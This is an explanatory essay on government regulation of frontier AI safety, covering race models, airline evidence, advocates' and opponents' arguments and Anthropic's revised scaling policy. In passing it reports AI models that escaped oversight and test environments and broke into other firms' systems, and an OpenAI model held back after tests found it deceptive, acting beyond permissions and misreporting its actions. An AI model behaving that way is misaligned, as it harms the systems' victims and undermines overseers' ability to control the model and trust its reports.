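# Government Regulation of AI Safety and the Trustworthiness of Regulators

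## The argument for binding rules and its main terms

Government regulation of AI safety uses law to make companies that build artificial intelligence guard against serious harm, for example by testing systems before release, reporting accidents, or keeping the means to switch systems off. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants have had such rules for decades, but for AI they are recent, few and disputed. The dispute is over whether companies would take enough care without a legal obligation, and whether a public body could supervise them well enough to deserve the power. By December 2026, both questions were before the United States Congress, where members of both parties had put forward bills and outlines of bills.

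### Frontier AI and the price of caution

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. The main US builders are OpenAI (led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (led by Dario Amodei), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the newest models solve complicated, multi-step problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

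Safety work costs such a company money and slows it down. A finished model earns nothing while testers examine it, and a rival may release first. The staff who look for dangerous behaviour could be building the next product, and the chips they use could be training it. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, was asked about companies setting aside roughly a third of their computing power for safety testing. He doubted that they would do it unprompted, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had slowed some of its most advanced projects to strengthen safety and security, and called the change "a very painful retooling". Soon afterwards, as Entrepreneur reported in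 *He Helped Create Modern AI*, OpenAI held back a new model because tests had found it deceptive and prone to act beyond its permissions.

### The five premises

The case for government rules is a chain of claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different links.

1. Competition for profit leads frontier companies to take less care than they otherwise would.
2. The companies cannot reliably bind themselves to take more.
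3. Rules that a public body enforces can restore the missing care.
4. A regulator can be competent enough, and independent enough, to enforce those rules.
5. The public can tell whether the regulator is competent and independent, and will support it if it is.

If all five hold, government should set the safety rules for frontier AI and make companies obey them.

The claim about competition is that it causes safety erosion, a fall in the care a company takes (testing, safeguards, delay before release) below what it would choose without commercial pressure. Competition worsens a problem that would exist without it. Some of the harm from a careless release is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who made the decision. If a model helps a thief break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients are harmed, and even a company with no competitors might give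 their loss too little weight. Competition adds a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party does best by acting one way, yet all would be better off if all acted another way. Every company may want all of them to test for longer, but none wants to be the only one that waits.

The danger alone would not justify a regulator, because a company that saw it could promise to be careful. The argument therefore needs its second premise, that such promises do not hold when money is at stake. If they did, the state would have little to add. The third premise also needs its own support, because a rule can be vague or weakly enforced, or it can force companies to spend money on the wrong precautions.

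The first three premises support the need for a remedy, while the last two concern whoever administers it and make up the problem of trust. Someone can accept that competition lowers care, that company promises fail and that enforcement works in principle, and still reject the conclusion because they do not trust the regulator.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for an industry. It is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable in a stated task, whether or not anyone believes so. Trust is other people's willingness to rely on it. People may distrust an agency that does its work well. They may also trust one that has undergone regulatory capture, in which an agency's decisions steadily shift towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's, and then the rules fail while people still feel protected.

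The fifth premise belongs in the argument for a political reason. Inspectors can find a violation whether or not voters trust them, but legislators create agencies, fund them and can abolish them, and an agency that orders a rich and popular company to stop will need political support. The Associated Press reports that Americans overwhelmingly want government to make human control of AI a priority, but a person can want that without trusting the officials who would have to deliver it.

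### The advocates' case

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined nineteen other organisations and five individuals in a letter to the party leaders in the US Senate, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The other signatories included groups as different as Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. They wrote after a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and, in some cases, broken into computer systems.

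Their main demand is that government, rather than companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also want compulsory evaluation by outsiders, which would give a legal role to independent verifiers (private auditors or evaluators that check a company's safety claims under public rules). They ask Congress to let states go further than federal law, and so oppose pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

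The letter covers the five premises unevenly. The signatories say almost nothing about competition and argue mainly that company promises are unreliable. They cite the companies' record of releasing products that endangered users, being less than open about losing control of unreleased models, and offering transparency that extends "only as far as tech companies will allow". This record supports distrust of the companies, but it does not show that a federal standard would have prevented the incidents, which the signatories only assert. They do not discuss whether a federal agency could do the work or whether anyone would believe it.

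Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made the same case on 19 November 2026, when she published the outline of a bill with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said in a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. She proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy more modestly stressed that a company should be able to show it has done the necessary safety work and that outsiders should check that work. Their agreement shows that a conservative can favour binding rules without much enthusiasm for a large agency.

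Hinton comes closer to stating the whole argument. At a press conference on 8 October 2024, recorded in the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), he argued that governments should force large companies to provide computing power for safety research. Two months later, in *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) told his Nobel audience that there was now evidence that if companies build superhuman machines in pursuit of short-term profit, "our safety will not be the top priority." He did not say there what the evidence was. His better argument is in the June 2024 interview about computing power, where he guessed that companies might not object to a heavy safety requirement if it bound all of them, because it "would be equally difficult for all of them". This is the standard solution to a collective-action problem, since a common duty removes the disadvantage of being careful, at least among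 the companies that the law covers.

Hinton is less optimistic about governments than his proposals suggest. During Nobel week he said that they were "unwilling to regulate themselves" over weapons that choose their own targets, and pointed out that European rules exempt military uses of AI, as CKPG Today reported in *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*. Fortune reported in April 2025 that he said the big companies were lobbying for less regulation and the public would have to press governments to act. On that view, public support has to come before a regulator, because the companies' lobbying would otherwise succeed.

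Some of the people the rules would bind have asked for them. Amodei called in 2026 for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", modeled on the agency that oversees American aviation, and in September he wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". As an executive in the industry, he is a useful witness for the first premise, though not a disinterested one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the race and noted that Anthropic was then winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, said more bluntly that the industry likes regulation as long as the industry has designed it. These complaints are reasons for care over who drafts the rules, but they don't show that Amodei was wrong about competition.

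### The opponents' case

Many opponents think that the market and companies' own policies protect people better than a statute would. A company that sells an unreliable model loses customers, and its investors have money at stake. Its engineers know the model better than any official does. They can rewrite a safety policy in weeks, while a legislature may take years to pass a law that is then out of date. Rules also delay some useful systems and prevent others from ever arriving, and accident reports don't record those losses. In the autumn of 2026, Altman argued for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

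The model that OpenAI held back is evidence for this view, since the company made the decision itself and bore the cost. But the model exceeded its instructions and misreported what it did, faults that paying customers would have minded. Market pressure protects people who are not customers less. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was the victim of an automated hack in the summer of 2026, and a victim cannot punish the developer of the attacking system by withdrawing its business. The dispute therefore depends largely on how the danger is divided between customers and bystanders, which nobody has measured well.

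Other opponents concede that companies are imperfect but consider government worse. *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, a September 2026 Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial reprinted under that title in the Times Leader, describes AI executives' new support for oversight as a familiar attempt at regulatory capture. It argues that industry-approved rules would make the dominance of today's leading companies nearly permanent and might shield them from lawsuits when their systems do damage. It doubts that more than a handful of officials, if that many, understand the models, and adds that slowing America would not slow China. If it is right about capture, a bad regulator is worse than none, because the public gets the companies' own preferences along with a barrier to new competitors and weaker rights in court.

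Some people who want much more regulation share this distrust. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, writes that political money has distorted Congress, that the courts go easy on corporate lawbreaking, and that the Trump administration has sunk into "naked corruption" and stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. Yet she wants Congress to require testing and independent supervision, and she cites railways and nuclear energy as dangerous technologies that the country learned to govern. She and the Nevada editors agree on much of the diagnosis. They disagree about whether government's defects can be repaired, and about the comparison that matters in practice, between a flawed agency and companies that answer only to their customers and the courts.

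All five premises could be true and still matter little if there were not much harm to prevent. In *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, Marc Hyden doubts the danger and groups the latest warnings with the prophecy that the world would end in December 2012. The break-ins of 2026 make such doubt hard to maintain about ordinary harms such as hacking, but they are much weaker evidence about human extinction.

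### Four ways to hold a company to account

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from calling every kind of restraint "regulation". Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes its own rules, checks its own compliance and decides what follows from a breach. Khan's example is Meta, which began a series of self-governance initiatives around 2018. These seemed meant to keep government away, she writes, and jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. One social-media company's record proves little about AI developers, but it illustrates the weakness of self-regulation, which is that the people who hold the evidence of harm would be embarrassed by releasing it.

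A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company can change or drop without legal penalty. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors. A company that dismisses those auditors risks embarrassment, but if a statute required them, it would risk a legal penalty.

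That penalty makes the rule binding. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a body that can detect a breach and punish or stop it. Hinton's favourite example is the US Food and Drug Administration, and he wants something similar for AI. A drug maker must convince the agency before it may sell a new medicine, which he estimates takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. A binding rule need not go so far. The outline from Jacobs and her colleagues relies more on published safety plans, incident reports and penalties than on a licence for each model. Such rules usually come late. The Los Angeles Times columnist recounts that doctors had identified black lung in the mid-nineteenth century, but coal dust did not come under federal oversight until 1969, and that Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the crash of 1929.

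Liability means paying for harm afterwards. Someone injured by a product sues the maker, and a court decides whether the maker was negligent or the product defective. People have already brought a number of such suits against AI companies, and Khan notes that several judges have let them proceed past the first stage. Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. No agency has to understand a model before its release. But liability relies heavily on the courts, which Khan thinks are too gentle with corporations. The victim must also be able to trace the injury, and the defendant must be rich enough to pay for it. Thalidomide, a drug of the 1950s, caused severe birth defects that damages could compensate for but not undo. Hinton told The Guardian that it taught that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it",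 in an interview quoted in the Tom's Guide article *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

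## How competition can lower spending on safety

The externality and the collective-action problem can both lead a frontier company to take less care, but they call for different remedies. The companies could solve the collective-action problem by agreeing to wait, if they could enforce the agreement. The externality would remain, because they would have no reason to consider the harm to outsiders when they set the terms.

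### Two firms, two speeds

Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of AI system, and whichever ends up leading the market wins a prize worth 100. Each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of the prize. If only one is Fast, it wins 80% of the time. But each Fast firm adds a 10% chance of a disaster, which would cost each firm 100.

When both are Careful, each expects 50. If one goes Fast, it expects 80 from the prize minus 10 for the risk of disaster, or 70. Its Careful rival bears the same risk but expects only 20 from the prize, which leaves 10. If both go Fast, their chances are even again but the risk doubles, so each expects 50 minus 20, or 30.

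If its rival is Careful, a firm therefore gets 70 by going Fast and 50 by being Careful. If its rival is Fast, it gets 30 by going Fast and 10 by being Careful. Fast is better by 20 in either case, so both firms choose it and get 30 each, though each would get 50 if both were Careful. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. Firms can make these choices even if they understand the danger and are not reckless.

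The result depends on the numbers. Going Fast alone raises a firm's chance of the prize by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30, while the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by 10. If haste raised the chance only from 50% to 55%, the gain would be 5, and Careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Fast becomes the better choice only when haste raises the chance above 60%. Neither firm would go Fast if each stood to lose more than 300 in a disaster. Competition therefore lowers care only when haste gives a firm a large enough advantage and the firm's own loss from a disaster is not too large.

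If a disaster also causes a loss of 1,000 for people outside the contest, each Fast firm imposes an expected loss of 100 on them.

| Choices | Payoffs to the two firms | Expected loss to outsiders | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 50 and 50 | 0 | 100 |
| One Fast, one Careful | 70 and 10 | 100 | −20 |
| Both Fast | 30 and 30 | 200 | −140 |

Neither firm bears the loss to outsiders, so that loss doesn't affect either firm's choice. In this version, a pact between the firms would still protect the public, but only because the firms also do better when both are Careful. Suppose that a Fast firm earns an extra 25 from earlier sales. Two Fast firms now expect 55 each, against 50 for two Careful ones, so they would agree to go Fast. Outsiders would still face an expected loss of 200. Even a firm with no rival would go Fast, since the extra 25 outweighs its own expected loss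 of 10. Mergers and industry agreements can therefore end a race and still leave firms taking too little care. A sufficiently large and certain penalty for going Fast could address both competition and the firms' lack of incentive to prevent losses to outsiders.

### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its system first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system avoids disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

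Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary over a range of width μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by dropping precautions.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, n teams settle on the safety level

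s = μ / (e × n)

or on complete safety if the fraction comes to 1 or more. The formula balances a gain against a cost. A team that trims its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win, by an amount proportional to 1/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. In return it runs more danger in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the risk of disaster 60%. If enmity falls by half, the risk with five teams drops to 20%.

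Risk can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with the same μ and e, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when both know both. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, which it has less reason to do when it can't see the rival's position. This counts against the assumption that openness always helps, but the result applies only to information about capability. A company could in principle publish the results of its safety tests without revealing how close it was to its next model.

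This model includes only the competing teams, and a disaster caused by the winner harms it as much as the losers. Without enmity, every team would choose complete safety. All the danger therefore comes from the wish to win, which makes the model a clear demonstration of the collective-action problem. But Armstrong and his colleagues made the stark assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that everything depends on the first system, and they did not estimate either from data.

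*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, rather than firms whose capabilities differ by chance. The firms are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, which raises both total speed and the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

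They also identified a critical market size, below which reaching AGI is worth more to a firm than the expected harm. Above that size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explained the reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita work. Firms keep racing "because other firms are racing", she said. A catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

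The two-firm example can produce the same trap if each firm loses 280 in a disaster instead of 100. Fast is still the better choice, now by only 2, and two Fast firms each expect to lose 6. A firm that withdrew would expect to lose more, 28, because it would give up its chance at the prize while its rival could still cause a disaster. Neither firm therefore gains by leaving, even though both would be better off if nobody could build the system.

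This could explain why executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology, without assuming that they are lying about either. Companies suspected of seeking regulation only to shut out competitors may also have another motive. Bueno de Mesquita told the school that a firm may accept a constraint because it binds its rivals too, as Hinton guessed. That motive is self-interested, but a rule that served it could also benefit the public. The model cannot show whether a particular proposal would do so, because that depends on the proposal's contents.

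Competition authorities usually prefer more firms to fewer, but in this model consolidation can improve welfare. Restricting chips or other resources doesn't always help. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they also lower the danger when the market is below the critical size, because firms use some of them for safety, and raise the danger when it is above that size.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms can release their technologies either earlier or later than firms that maximise their joint profit would. They may release too early when the first to release has an advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are very similar. But a firm may also wait so that it can learn from a competitor's mistakes. Waiting for this reason only makes sense if the competitor's failure would leave the other firms in business, so it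 is a much better strategy when the risk is a faulty product than when it is a catastrophe that would destroy the whole industry.

### How much each cause contributes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much of a race comes from rivalry for a prize and how much from indifference to other people's losses. The paper considers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies go through this period, each with its own growing stock of computing power. Each company gives 5% of that power to safety research, decides how much of the rest to use to make its models more capable, and uses what remains to serve customers.

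In Gan's model, more capable AI systems are more dangerous, both during training and afterward. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and reduces both dangers. Going slower therefore means reaching each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also means longer exposure to the risk from existing systems. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the added knowledge usually outweighs the risk of waiting. A catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out the stakes of all three. But a company that is ahead of its rivals has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

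When the three companies race, they put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, they take 69 months to finish and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The gap between them comes from what each side demands in return for another month of delay. A racing company accepts the month only if it reduces the total hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe, added up over the period) by at least

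N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of waiting for money), κ measures how much early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points comes from the externality, since each company counts only a third of the danger it adds and so wants a month to save three times as much. The prize supplies the remaining 7.5. An industry that decided for all three companies together would accept the month for 0.25%, because a delay shared by everyone costs nobody a place in the race.

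These hurdles are harder to convert into shares of the risk. If Gan removes the contest and keeps the externality, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance drops only to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds more strongly to every reward for speed. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

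This externality is narrower than the one that concerns most advocates of regulation. Gan counts the danger that each company creates for the other two, but not harm to the public or consumers' gains from getting better AI sooner. Even the common rule leaves these out, since it is the pace that a perfectly disciplined cartel would choose for itself. Counting everyone's losses would make the externality matter more, though the best pace for society would also depend on how much people value the benefits.

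The model is also weaker evidence that a race exists than its precise results might suggest. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats both as illustrations. Gan also assumed the 50% share for capability research and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would arrive at that share. The exercise can show how strong the incentive to win would have to be to produce such a race. But if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, but reasonably argues that they did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, in which the danger should be higher.

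The common rule would nearly halt capability research by limiting it to 0.06% of computing power. It is hard to imagine a government enforcing that for nearly six years. Gan also tried a rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, which resulted in a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is still much lower than 75%, and is probably a fairer estimate of what a common rule might do.

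Restraint by one company achieves less than the same limit on all three. If a single company cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two, still free to respond, reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement from limiting all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful because, in their model, a company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize, and a small act of restraint can even make them speed up. The theory therefore leaves open how much one careful company can do.

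Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026 and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each company could still choose its own pace and would gain as much as before by speeding up. But the accord's audits could reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety. When Gan raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on research lowered it to 4%.

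In the scenario behind the 54% figure, the companies respond to the larger safety share by raising capability research to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. No real company would do that for long. It happens because Gan leaves income from customers out of the companies' goals. That omission matters less for a company with distant ambitions and patient investors than for one that has to pay its bills. In a companion paper about a single company, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that by one frontier company's own accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went on something other than paying customers. In that paper, a regulator can increase safety research by taking computing power from customers, most of it early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, without postponing any advance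 in capability. A company can therefore sometimes do more safety research without falling behind in the race, if its customers will accept less service.

The race in Gan's model also stops if every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research adds to a danger that it shares in full, so all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding about openness concerns a different case, in which teams learn how capable a rival is without becoming more capable themselves. Gan's companies receive the rival's actual discoveries. In practice, publication would fall well short of this ideal, because companies release findings late, keep some to themselves, and cannot stop foreign competitors from reading the rest.

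### When customers pay for safety

Unlike Gan's race, the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) centres on customers. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay more for a safer language model, so the supplier can profit from safety even if nobody blames it for the bad advice.

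Tsoy writes each agency's cost per unit of sales as

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the penalty for falling short of perfect training. The supplier's safety training is n and the agency's own is k, both measured in number of examples. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the supplier's training carries over to the agency's work, and β reflects how quickly accidents decline as training increases. Each extra batch of data prevents fewer accidents than the one before. Both supplier and agency keep investing until another batch would cost more than it brings in.

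Competition among the agencies makes them more careful. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so together they invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The case for regulation assumes that competition has the opposite effect. Even among these agencies, fiercer competition doesn't always increase investment, because it also shrinks their profits and can leave them with less reason to invest.

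The supplier may invest too little in safety because it negotiates a fee with each agency separately and receives only part of what a safer model is worth to them. If it captures half, an improvement that costs 7 and is worth 10 to the agencies brings the supplier only 5, so it will not make the improvement. The agencies would gladly cover the shortfall together, but in separate negotiations none has a reason to pay for a benefit that the others will share. The collective-action problem has moved from the companies that build AI to the businesses that buy it.

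Tsoy's result and Gan's can both be right because they concern different harms and different competitors. Tsoy covers frequent, limited errors, such as toxic language or bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. Tsoy's main model also has only one supplier, so that supplier's customers compete with each other, but frontier companies do not.

Profit supports safety when the person harmed is a paying customer who can trace the harm to the product and can bargain or go elsewhere. A small business whose chatbot keeps misleading people will soon find out and complain. But bystanders such as Hugging Face have no such leverage over the developer, and buyers cannot learn from experience how likely a model is to cause a disaster that has never happened. The timing of rewards also matters. Tsoy's agencies compete for sales they can win back later by improving their service, while Gan's companies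 compete for a prize that depends on arriving early. When Gan makes early arrival half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If customers can easily switch to a later, better model, the market is closer to that milder contest.

A single company may take the time to train its chatbot not to give bad legal advice, because its customers would punish it for that, and still rush to release a model that can break into other people's systems. A good record on ordinary product safety is therefore weak evidence of how a company handles dangers to bystanders.

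### What airlines show

These models describe possible effects of competition, and economists have looked for evidence of its actual effects in older industries with long accident records. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large scheduled passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and lesser incidents. The relationship was strongest among the smaller carriers.

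This fits the idea that companies short of money spend less on safety. But competition is only one possible cause of low profits. Expensive fuel or a recession can also reduce an airline's profits, and bad management could lower both its profits and its safety. Rose's finding therefore supports one step in the argument, that financial pressure leads to accidents, but doesn't show that competition causes the pressure.

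Airline deregulation came closer to a direct test. In 1978 the United States began to lift federal control of air fares and routes, which exposed established airlines to much more competition. If competition by itself lowers safety, accidents should have risen above their previous trend. Rose calculated the trend from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to 1986. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, she found accident rates after deregulation "quite close to, or slightly below" the trend. The article's author and the economist William Shughart had together studied fatality rates at the major airlines from 1964 to 1986 and also found no harmful effect.

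The airlines' safety record after Congress freed fares and routes counts against any simple claim that more competition means less safety. But federal safety rules and inspections stayed in place, and they limited how far airlines competing on price could cut spending on maintenance or training. The record is good evidence that competition and safety can coexist under binding rules. It cannot show how the same airlines would have behaved without those rules, and frontier AI companies are closer to that situation.

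Later research also complicates the link between profit and safety. BYU News describes a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, in which Madsen, a BYU researcher, compared each airline's results with its profit goal. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded the goal, an accident became 7% less likely. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and least safe when they were close to the goal, perhaps because a small saving could then decide whether managers reached it. Madsen doubted that anyone was consciously cutting safety to meet a profit goal.

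If that explanation is right, a company's losses are a poor measure of the pressure on it, and a better measure is how much difference saving a little money or moving a few weeks faster could make. Similarly, the leader in the Armstrong model takes the greatest risks when the next team is close behind.

Market pressure also encourages safety more for airlines than for frontier AI developers. A crash kills the airline's customers, it happens in public, and investigators can usually find the cause. Passengers can then avoid the airline, so its owners have a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes.

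## What AI companies have done with their own safety promises

Outsiders can check which safety promises frontier AI companies have kept, which ones they have changed and what reasons they gave. They don't have decades of accident reports to study, as economists do for airlines, because frontier companies have published detailed safety policies only since 2023 and the catastrophes those policies address have not happened.

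### What would count as evidence

A changed safety promise proves little by itself, because a policy written for the chatbots of 2023 may be wrong for the models of 2026. The change is good evidence that competition makes companies less careful if it lets the company take fewer precautions, the company states a commercial or competitive reason (or its documents reveal one), and no other explanation fits better. One other explanation is that the original threshold was badly set, since a careful company would correct it even without competitors.

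When a company drops a safety promise, anyone who relied on it loses its protection, even if the company had an excellent reason. A dropped promise can therefore be strong evidence that such promises don't bind companies, but only weak evidence that competition is to blame.

Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny. A company shows very little by keeping a promise that is easy to keep, but if it keeps one that hurts its business while rivals catch up, that is evidence against both premises.

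### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments, which required the company to have stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

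The promise had some effect. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that the policy pushed staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that the company developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to comply. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as effective, but the filters and the other companies' frameworks do exist.

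Anthropic also missed or loosened some of the policy's requirements in small ways. In the version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the deadline to six months so that testers would not have to rush. In May 2025, when it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor change. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have fitted the standard to the defences it already had. But it did not cite competition as a reason, and the original standard may have been unrealistic, so neither change is strong evidence about the effects of competition.

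Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them alone. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

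An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. In one case, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. In another, every close competitor can make such an argument, and Anthropic would wait until its own precautions were at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous.

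The company mainly cites a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical account, thezvi reports that Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments.

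Anthropic offers other explanations too. One is that its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that they are safe, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Another explanation is that, at the higher levels, the old policy might have required security that no company can provide alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report's statement that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

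Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to change how a company measures danger, but not to drop its duty to stop when it can't show that a model is safe. Anthropic kept that duty for the case in which it is far ahead, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Measuring the capability and making the safety argument are just as hard in that case, and the difference is whether a rival is close. Judging by the text, competition explains the missing promise better than ambiguous thresholds do.

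The point about impossible security is harder to dismiss. If a company cannot build the required safeguard on its own, promising to wait for it means promising to stop indefinitely. Even a company with no rivals might refuse to stop, because part of the risk of continuing falls on other people.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It fears that less careful companies would take its place, and it doesn't mention lost revenue. The argument may seem convenient, since continuing also protects a business that investors have valued at $965 billion, but that doesn't prove bad faith. The safety argument is uncertain. In Gan's model, restraint by a single company still made a catastrophe less likely. But the model assumes that all companies put the same share into safety, so it doesn't test Anthropic's concern.

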